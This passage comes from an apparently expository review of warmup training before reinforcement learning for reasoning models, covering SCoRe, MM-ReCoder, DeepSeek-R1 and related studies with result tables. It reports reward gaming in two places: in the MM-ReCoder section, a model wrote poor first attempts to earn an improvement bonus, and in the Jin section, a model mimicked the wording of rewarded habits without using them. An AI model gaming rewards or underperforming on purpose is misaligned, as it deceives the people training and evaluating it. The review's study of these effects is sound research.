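Cai and colleagues then used search programs to write the warmup solutions for three tasks, with a chosen number of wrong turns followed by backtracking. In Arc 1D, the easiest task, the model must work out the rule that transforms a row of cells. Each table entry below gives accuracy after reinforcement learning, first for Qwen2.5-3B and then for Llama-3.2-3B.

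| Task | No backtracks | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 90.1 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 85.3 | 86.1 / 87.2 | 84.8 / 82.6 |
| Countdown | 38.9 / 37.6 | 69.7 / 63.0 | 60.8 / 48.2 | 32.4 / 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 14.4 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 23.4 | 28.9 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 26.9 |

The Countdown row supports Gandhi and colleagues on the value of backtracking but shows that too much can undo the benefit. On Arc 1D, backtracking only did harm. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the warmup. The Sudoku results are too erratic to establish a precise rule, since the Qwen model scored 28.9% with five backtracks and 0% with either one or ten.

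They also shuffled their best datasets so that each solution followed the wrong problem. The examples still contained well-formed reasoning and backtracking, but on Countdown and Arc 1D, the models gained negligible reward over 60 to 80 updates and then stagnated. A warmup solution can apparently be useful even if its answer is wrong, as long as it is an attempt at the problem it accompanies.

In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning habits into existing correct solutions. One habit is starting to calculate a quantity too early, noticing that information is missing, and going back. The others are writing out intermediate calculations and gathering the relevant facts before a step. On a set of synthetic arithmetic word problems, reinforcement learning raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40.2% to 46.2% after an ordinary warmup, and from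 44.8% to 91.4% after a warmup with the added habits. The score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 29.6% to 31.0% after the ordinary warmup, and from 40.4% to 64.6% after the warmup with the added habits.

Their analysis separates the effect of the habits from the effect of a higher pass rate. For GRPO, they show that the improvement from training on one question is proportional to

√(α(1−α)) × (a term for how much that question's answers affect others),

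where α is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The first factor is largest when half are right and falls to zero at either extreme. A warmup can therefore help by moving α towards one half or by making what the model learns from one question more useful on others.

On a second set of reasoning problems, the pass rate cannot explain why the warmup with added habits led to a higher final score. The Qwen model scored 13.6% after the ordinary warmup and only 2.2% after the one with added habits. If every question had those pass rates, the first factor would be 0.34 for the ordinary warmup and 0.15 for the other, so the ordinary warmup should have had the advantage. But after reinforcement learning, the model reached 37.8% with the ordinary warmup and 55.2% with the added habits.

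### The same test in web search

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025), Jin, Paladugu and Xiong trained models on a very different task, answering questions by searching the web in several steps. They also compared successful and failed attempts, and identified four useful habits: checking information across sources, judging which sources are reliable, changing the search strategy, and recovering from mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the warmup examples.

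| Warmup for Qwen3-1.7B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, not selected for habits | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| All four habits, correct answers | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| All four habits, wrong answers | 9.3% | 23.5% |

The scores are averages over three web benchmarks. The warmup with wrong answers had the lowest immediate score but nearly matched the best score after reinforcement learning. Choosing a warmup by its immediate score would have favoured the one without selected habits. Each warmup used about 20,000 search steps, but the examples with all four habits were longer, averaging 7.6 steps when the answer was wrong and 5.9 when it was right, compared with 3.9 in the examples selected only for correct answers. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to search for longer.

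Jin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a habit the model already has. Without a warmup, most of the habits became less common during training, and recovery from mistakes fell from 39.7% of attempts to 11.2%. Adding a reward for each habit raised that figure to 86.5% but gave worse overall results than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect the model learned to imitate the wording of the habits without using them to solve problems.

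*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, without reinforcement learning, that is consistent with the result on wrong answers. Fine-tuning on 50 wrong solutions activated a base model's reasoning about as well as fine-tuning on 50 correct ones. The paper suggests that many of the wrong solutions still contained valid intermediate steps.

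### A warmup in which wrong answers did harm

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which can already follow instructions. The warmup taught the model several ways to solve each problem, such as working backwards or splitting it into simpler parts. The model wrote its own solutions to grade-school word problems, using prompts that described which approach to take. For each problem and approach, the researchers sampled 128 solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the one that best followed the approach.

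This warmup helped when the answers were correct. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average pass@64 was 46.3% before any training and 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that training reduced the variety of the model's solutions. With a warmup on 16 approaches per problem, the average was 48.1%. Variety also mattered more than the number of problems. A warmup on 463 problems with 16 solutions each worked better than a warmup on 7,408 problems with one solution each.

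The researchers then used solutions that followed the same kinds of approach but reached wrong answers. Average pass@k fell for every value of k, and the models scored lower on all six benchmarks than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

The type of mistake may explain the conflict with the Countdown results. A Countdown attempt can fail without any arithmetic errors because it never finds the right combination. A wrong answer to a word problem usually means that a step was wrong, so training on it teaches the mistake as well as the approach. The habits also differ, since verification and backtracking help a model catch errors, while working backwards is mainly a way to start a problem. RRV and colleagues did not test these explanations. The evidence so far supports using wrong answers in a warmup only when the reasoning is mostly sound, and it does not show that correctness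 is unimportant in general.

Reinforcement learning led the model to combine the approaches in ways the warmup had not demonstrated. On one set of 30 competition problems, the share of sampled solutions that used more than one approach rose from 23.3% to 56.7%. With one solution per problem, that is 7 solutions before and 17 after.

### Other model families and longer preparation

*SimpleRL-Zoo* tracked similar habits outside Countdown, during reinforcement learning without a warmup, and also found differences between model families. Two Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters showed these habits strongly from the start and changed little, while Mistral-7B showed few at any point. This fits the idea that the starting model matters, but the families differ in much more than their habits.

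In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen does by adding a long mid-training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Without this stage, Llama-3.2-3B often gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The researchers trained the model on 200 billion tokens, mostly of high-quality mathematical text, and then on another 20 billion that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

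That is more than 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues used in their pretraining experiment, though the goal was broader, to improve the model at mathematics in general. Training on it also taught the model knowledge and question formats along with reasoning habits, so we cannot tell from the result how much the habits contributed.

In smaller trials of 20 billion tokens each, training on one collection of mathematical text greatly improved the results of reinforcement learning, while another collection gave only marginal gains and left the model repeating itself. Long worked solutions raised performance but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length. Raising the length limit gradually, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept training stable for 400 steps.

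Scores before reinforcement learning were again a poor predictor of scores afterward. Models mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens performed about equally well at first, but the 100-billion-token model did better after reinforcement learning.

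## SCoRe and other warmups that use reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama by training it to imitate examples of checking and backtracking. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried using imitation to teach a related skill, correcting a finished answer, but the model mostly learned to leave the answer unchanged. Their method, SCoRe, therefore uses reinforcement learning for both the warmup and the main training.

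### Answering twice

In SCoRe, the model answers a question, reads an instruction to correct any error in its solution, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to determine whether to change anything. In one example, the task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model reduces this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

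Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Google model used for the mathematics experiments, was bad at correcting its own answers. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

### Why imitation failed

Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. One followed STaR for three rounds, keeping the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The other, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with correct ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were correct, to teach the model not to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

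| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In plain STaR's examples the first answer was always wrong, so the model was never trained to keep a right one. Adding pairs in which both answers were correct made it more likely to keep its first answer. In the last row, no second attempt corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". Accuracy doesn't fall, but the second answers become less varied, and the fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged.

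Imitation also taught the model to correct the original model's errors, which were in the training data, rather than the new errors it makes once trained. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning solves this second problem because it trains on the model's latest answers, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

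In an invented example with 100 training problems, one model gets 60 right on its first attempt and fixes the other 40 on its second. Another has memorized the answers, so it gets all 100 right on its first attempt and repeats them on its second. Both earn the same reward because all their second answers are correct, but only the first model has learned to correct mistakes on new problems.

A warmup for self-correction should produce a variety of second answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Kumar and colleagues rejected supervised fine-tuning as the warmup because it reduced that variety. Their ablations don't include a supervised warmup followed by SCoRe's main stage, so the case against such a warmup rests on how badly supervised fine-tuning did alone.

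### Holding the first answer in place

Stage I of SCoRe is the warmup. It maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where x is the problem, y₂ is the second answer, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. π(·|x) gives the model's probabilities for each possible first answer, and π_ref(·|x) gives the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics, ten times that of a milder penalty that applies throughout training.

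The penalty limits how much reward the model can get by copying its first answers. If those answers stay about as accurate as the original model's, repeating them gets only about 53% of the second answers right, and the model has to correct mistakes to do better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first answers improve as well, so the reward for copying them keeps rising.

Stage II drops the strict penalty and rewards both attempts. The second attempt also earns a progress bonus, which makes its reward

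r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10.

If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, the second attempt receives a reward of 1 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 11.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

If the two rewards were added together, the model could earn 11 by answering incorrectly and then correctly, compared with 2 for answering correctly twice. SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, so an incorrect first answer earns nothing.

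The bonus may also explain why Stage I has to come first. The second attempt's average reward is the first attempt's accuracy plus 11 times the share of answers fixed minus the share broken. For the untrained model this is 0.526 + 11 × (0.046 − 0.158), or about −0.71, while copying every first answer would earn 0.526. A model that went straight to Stage II would therefore start with a strong incentive to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it fits their view that Stage I makes the collapse less likely.

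### Results with and without Stage I

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

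SCoRe improved the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 points, mostly because the model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. A model that never changed an answer would have gained 11.2 of those points. The share of problems where the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Among problems the model first got wrong, the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

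Removing Stage I lowered the second answer's accuracy by 3.0 points and the gain from correction by 2.2 points, or 15 and 11 of the 500 problems. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every method the same number of samples and updates, so the comparison is fairly even, but they report only one score per version, so differences this small could be partly chance. The training curves are better evidence of how the collapse happens. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model quickly stopped proposing different second answers, while SCoRe's model kept doing so.

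The gain was larger on programming. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, SCoRe raised the improvement between attempts from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when Pair-SFT revised its own programs, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first.

### SCoRe on other models

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reimplemented SCoRe to compare it with Self-Disagreement, the paper's own method, which trains a model to judge arguments against its answers. The reimplementation used Qwen3-8B, which is newer than the Gemini models, and Gemma-2 9B, which is about as old as they are.

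The test is harder than a plain second attempt. The model answers, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, and then gives a final answer. Each cell below shows the accuracy of the first and final answers, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 54.1% → 50.1% | 37.0% → 23.1% |
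| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

SCoRe's final answers were more accurate than those from single-answer training, by 3 points on Qwen and 8 on Gemma, but less accurate than its own first answers. On Gemma, SCoRe's first answers were also less accurate than those from single-answer training, and they varied a lot between seeds. Stage I took up half of the 100-step run and kept the first answers close to the original model's, which may have left too little time to improve them.

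SCoRe's advantage disappeared when every model received the same first answer and the same counter-argument from an outside model. Its final accuracy was then within 1.5 points of the untrained model's in all four comparisons, while Self-Disagreement gained 6 to 14 points. SCoRe's training includes no counter-arguments, so this result shows a limit on how far its skill transfers. The training was also much shorter than the original 3,000 steps. Abbasloo and Cheng compare whole methods, so their results don't show whether Stage I matters on these models.

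### Single-answer and two-attempt warmups

A supervised warmup can itself cause the collapse. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look at a picture of a chart and write code that redraws it. After its first attempt, the model sees the chart its code produced, or the error message if the code crashed, and tries again. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the text, colours, layout and chart type match the original.

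| Stage of training | First attempt | Second attempt | Second attempts that repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.2 | 57.2 | 10.9% |
| After the single-answer warmup | 79.1 | 78.9 | 81.5% |
| After the two-attempt warmup | 75.2 | 73.5 | 2.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 84.8 | 2.2% |

The first warmup used 160,000 pairs of charts and code. It made the model much better at drawing charts, but the model then repeated its code in four out of five second attempts. The second warmup used 7,000 two-attempt examples from a much larger model, which Tang and colleagues kept only if the second attempt was clearly better. The model then started revising its code again, but its revisions made the charts worse on average until it was trained with reinforcement learning. The table tracks one model through successive stages, so it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning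 would have worked without the two-attempt warmup.

The reinforcement learning also had its own warmup stage, similar to SCoRe's Stage I. The model wrote one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and training changed only how it revised. All eight revisions started from the same code, so a good first attempt could not make a poor revision look good. The next stage trained the first attempt and the revision together.

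In trials with a simpler reward, a model trained on both attempts together from the start repeated its code 46.9% of the time and improved only 3.4% of the charts. When the revision stage came first, the model repeated its code 21.6% of the time and improved 12.1% of the charts, although this version may also have trained for longer. Tang and colleagues' explanation is similar to the SCoRe arithmetic: the model learned to repeat its code because revising working code lowered its score on average.

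They also tested a single reward for both attempts, with a small bonus when the second improved on the first. The model learned to write poor first attempts, which made the bonus easier to earn. Its score rose from 66.7 on the first attempt to 84.3 on the second, and 87.5% of its charts improved, but the final score was barely higher than the 83.9 it reached without the bonus. SCoRe prevents this by rewarding the two attempts separately.

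### Learning to revise before self-distillation

Imitation can work as a warmup for revision if the model knows whether its first answer was right. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, used it to prepare a model to act as its own teacher. The method has two phases:

1. The model answers a question, and a check compares the answer with the known one. If it is wrong, a prompt tells the model to start over, and if it is right, to rephrase it. The developers fine-tune the model on about 6,000 revisions that ended correctly.
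2. The model answers new questions. A frozen copy from the end of phase one reads each answer and the check's verdict, then gives its own probabilities for every next token, or piece of text. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

For an answer y to question x, the second phase minimises

Σₜ KL(π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_reviser(·|x, y, verdict, y₍<t₎)),

where t is a position in the answer and y₍<t₎ is the text before it. The model has to predict each token without the verdict, while the reviser has already seen the whole answer and whether it was right. A single yes-or-no check thus provides feedback on every token. In wrong answers, most of the difference falls on a small share of the tokens.

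On eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the warmup and 60.3% after the second phase. GRPO reached 53.1% on the same questions with a comparable sampling budget. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 41.1% to 50.3% and then 51.5%. The warmup therefore provided most of the gain, and the second phase mainly helped by halving the length of the answers.

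Self-distillation without the warmup gave only marginal gains on Qwen. The untrained model improved its answers by 1.1 points when it revised them with the verdict, compared with 5.0 points after the warmup, so there was little improvement to distill. But when a fixed amount of data was divided between the warmup and self-distillation, giving more of it to self-distillation produced the best final model.

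The verdict probably explains why imitation worked here but not for SCoRe. The Gemini model lost most of its points by changing correct answers, which a model that knows the verdict can avoid.

The improved model can also become the next teacher. Qwen's progress levelled off after about 400 steps of self-distillation from a frozen copy of itself. Replacing that copy with the newly trained model added at least 3 more points, so the plateau came from an outdated teacher.

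### Partial credit before all-or-nothing reward

SCoRe can start because the model already gets about half of its first answers right. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes a warmup for problems the model never solves. The paper introduces a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

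GRPO made no progress when the reward required passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Partial credit is a flawed goal because a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

*RL Grokking Recipe* therefore uses partial credit only as a warmup and switches to the all-or-nothing reward after those 100 steps. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the training puzzles. Then its accuracy rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

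The warmup only had to make success possible, not common. Each training step used 768 programs, from 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. If 0.01% of the programs are fully correct, a success appears about once every 13 steps, and at 0.5%, nearly four appear per step. Early successes are rare enough to explain a long plateau, and stopping the run after 400 steps would have made the warmup look like a failure.

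The same warmup failed on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution.

Another way to prepare the model was to train it on easier puzzles, but the choice of puzzles mattered. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised matching colour patterns and later mastered the target family of puzzles. Another practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them, and later stalled at a low pass rate. The two practice families were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching resembled the target task.

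### How long a warmup should last

A reinforcement learning warmup can be very short. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), Tan, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and found that 10 to 25 warmup steps worked best, roughly 3–7% of a run of about 350 steps.

Their warmup learns only from wrong answers, by making them less likely. It also leaves the question out of the update. The model still reads the question x when it writes an answer y, but training then lowers log π(y), the log-probability of the answer by itself, instead of log π(y|x). This works only if lowering one also lowers the other. To first order, it does when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning that

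∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y|x) > 0.

Tan and colleagues checked 400 answers and found no case where this product was negative.

After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B wrote 6.5 times as many reflective steps, such as stopping to check a result, and 14.9 times as many changes of approach. After the full run, it averaged 57.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for GRPO without a warmup. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.5% with the warmup and 57.0% without it.

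A shorter warmup didn't change the model's behaviour enough. A longer one made the model explore too much, and its answers became so long that they interfered with later training. Longer supervised warmups also did more harm in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

The type of warmup mattered too. A 20-step warmup that also learned only from wrong answers, but kept the question in the update, led to a final score of 54.4%, below the 55.8% with no warmup. That 1.4-point difference is small enough to be noise, but the 3.2-point gap between the two warmups is less likely to be noise.

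The best length also depends on what the warmup has to achieve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model needed about 100 steps of training with partial credit before it could produce complete solutions, and Abbasloo and Cheng spent half of each run on Stage I of SCoRe. Neither study tested a range of lengths, so the 10-to-25-step result may not apply to those warmups.

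## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and other runs that skipped the warmup

Some developers skip the warmup. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-R1, which began with a warmup on thousands of examples.

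The two models differ in several ways besides the warmup, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Smaller studies offer more direct comparisons, but their results conflict. The run without a warmup collapsed in one study and finished slightly ahead in another.

### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. The prompt described this format but included no worked examples.

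DeepSeek-R1-Zero gradually learned to reason at greater length and to check its own work. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in the model's answers. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000. Part of that last increase may be due to DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and answer length jumped.

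R1-Zero had enough correct answers to learn from. Its starting accuracy on AIME was 15.6%. If every question had that pass rate, 16 attempts at a question would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. On the hardest problems in MATH, its accuracy started at about 55% and reached 90%.

Pretraining may also have given R1-Zero some of what a warmup provides. Its base model, V3-Base, was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including plenty of worked solutions, and some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these answers deliberately, but it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from stronger models indirectly.

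The reward did nothing to make the reasoning readable. A correct solution that switched languages halfway through earned as much as a clear one.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek calls the motivation for R1's cold-start data "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning they can follow. To produce this data, R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and a filter kept the correct, readable ones. Another DeepSeek model then rewrote them in a more natural style and translated any reasoning in the wrong language. Human annotators wrote the examples that guided this rewriting and checked the results.

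Training had four stages, each of which produced a checkpoint:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start data, producing Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the model trained in stage two and added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks. It fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them, producing Dev3.
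4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1. The last 400 steps also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
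| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The warmup alone raised the base model's AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 59.0%. It used only a few thousand examples, but they contained reasoning that R1-Zero had needed thousands of training steps to develop. The resulting model, Dev1, was still 18.9 points behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap by 15 points.

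The scores do not suggest that the warmup raised the best score the model could reach in mathematics. R1 finished 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, or about half a question on a 30-question exam, and 9.3 points behind on CNMO, a Chinese competition. R1's lead was much larger in programming, where Dev1 was already 7.5 points ahead of R1-Zero.

DeepSeek gives no score for readability. The closest measures in the table are instruction following and ArenaHard, in which another model judges the answers. Dev1 scored well above R1-Zero on both, so the warmup probably made the model more pleasant to use.

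The warmup's effect on language mixing did not last without an added reward. DeepSeek tested this on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same cold-start data. During reinforcement learning with the usual rewards, the model mixed languages more and more. When DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language, the model's language stayed consistent, but its programming scores were slightly lower. A 1,000-word chain of reasoning with 150 words in the wrong language would earn 0.85 from this reward.

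### Why the pair is not a clean ablation

DeepSeek built R1's cold-start data from solutions generated by R1-Zero, so R1 is partly a product of the run without a warmup. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, but that figure leaves out the 101,000 spent on R1-Zero. A developer starting from scratch would need both runs, or another source of good solutions.

The final scores are especially weak evidence about the warmup because stage three restarted from V3-Base, discarding the warmup's changes to the weights. Any remaining effect came through the 600,000 solutions that the stage-two model had written, which were combined with 200,000 examples of other tasks before stage four added extra rewards.

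Dev2 is a better comparison with R1-Zero, since both had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and Dev2 had not yet been trained on the larger dataset. But Dev2 was also trained with the language reward, and DeepSeek limited its answers to 32,768 tokens during training. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised that limit, so Dev2's lower limit could account for some or all of its 3.9-point deficit on AIME.

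### Four more direct comparisons

*InftyThink+* and *ViPER* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which study reasoning and perception, ran reinforcement learning with and without a warmup. *Beyond Corrected Actions* made a similar comparison for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared different warmups.

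| Study | Task and model | Warmup source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InftyThink+* | Mathematics, apparently with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | A public set of worked solutions | Without the warmup, accuracy rose and then collapsed in both of two runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine detail in images, Qwen2.5-VL | 1,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Without the warmup, training reward started lower, took the lead after about 300 steps and finished marginally higher |
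| Zheng and colleagues | Problem solving, a 30-billion-parameter model | Several different cold starts | All finished at about the same level |
| *Beyond Corrected Actions* | Multi-step tasks with tools, a small model | Solutions from a stronger model | The warmup raised training reward but not success on held-out tasks |

Some of these outcomes are less informative than others, because Zhang and colleagues report only training reward for their comparison, and Zheng and colleagues' result does not cover a model with no warmup at all.

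### A collapse after early progress

InftyThink+ is a method for reasoning in segments. The model reasons for a while, writes a short summary, and continues with only the question and the summary in its context. To build the warmup data, the researchers cut existing worked solutions into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had another model summarise each one.

A model would probably struggle to discover this format through rewards. The format depends on marker tokens that the model has never used, and an attempt ends as soon as the model fails to write a summary. Without preparation, the model might never get past its first segment. The researchers argue that badly formed summaries would also make the reward too sparse and noisy to learn from.

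However, their experiment without a warmup does not appear to test this argument. They call it "vanilla RL", meaning ordinary reasoning in one piece, so the model did not have to write summaries. DeepSeek had apparently already fine-tuned the starting model on R1's 800,000 examples. If so, the run skipped only an additional warmup and still benefited from a very large earlier one.

Accuracy on three mathematics tests rose during the first half of this run, then fell sharply. At the same time, the model's entropy rose steeply, meaning it spread its probability over many more possible next tokens and its output became more random. A second run with identical settings collapsed in the same way. With the warmup, entropy stayed low.

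Training collapsed the same way twice, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't show what the warmup contributed. A shortage of correct answers probably didn't cause the collapse, since the model had been learning before it failed. The warmup made three passes over 114,000 examples, so the extra training alone could explain the difference.

A warmup did not guarantee stability either, as a fairly modest change to the reward destabilised a model that had been through one. In the segmented format, the researchers also tried multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that favoured fewer segments. If an attempt uses K segments out of a limit of five, let x = (K − 1)/5. Multiplying by 1 − x² worked well, but multiplying by 1 − x led to a sharp collapse on all three tests near the end of training. For an answer that took three segments, the factors are 0.84 and 0.60.

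In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's summaries with ones from a separate model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, so the warmed-up model's own summaries were not very good. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The warmup had taught the model to write summaries, and reinforcement learning then made them more useful.

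### A lead that disappeared

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on data that it largely made itself. The model described a picture, and an image generator redrew the picture from that description. Differences between the two pictures revealed mistakes in the description, and the model learned to list the corrections. In a second task, the generator edited a picture according to the model's instruction, and the model learned to work out that instruction from the before and after images.

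Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,000 worked examples of the two tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro before reinforcement learning, and started another copy directly on reinforcement learning. The copy without the warmup began with a much lower reward but was ahead after about 300 steps. They conclude that the warmup did not improve performance and may have limited the model's exploration.

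The way they calculate the reward makes an unprepared start easier. They split each response into sentences and count a sentence as correct if it is similar enough to one in the reference answer. The main part of the reward is

(share of sentences that are correct) × (share of the text that those sentences make up).

If half the sentences are correct and they make up half the text, the score is 0.25. The model can therefore learn from partly correct responses before it produces a fully correct one.

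The same formula makes the final difference hard to interpret, because it doesn't penalise omissions. A response that gives only one of five necessary corrections scores 1. The unprepared copy might have finished ahead because it picked up more detail, or because it learned to list only the safest corrections. The reference answers also came from Qwen's own data, so Gemini's writing style may have lowered the warmed-up copy's score. Benchmark scores for both copies would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the full method without a warmup. That method raised the average by 1.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter one.

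### Imitating an expert or learning from its criticism

The agent study's results before reinforcement learning show how unreliable a warmup on expert solutions can be. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, and three smaller models learned from its solutions how to handle airline and retail customer service and how to find and buy items in a simulated online shop.

| Task and student | Untrained | After imitating the expert | After learning from critiques |
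|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 46.6% |
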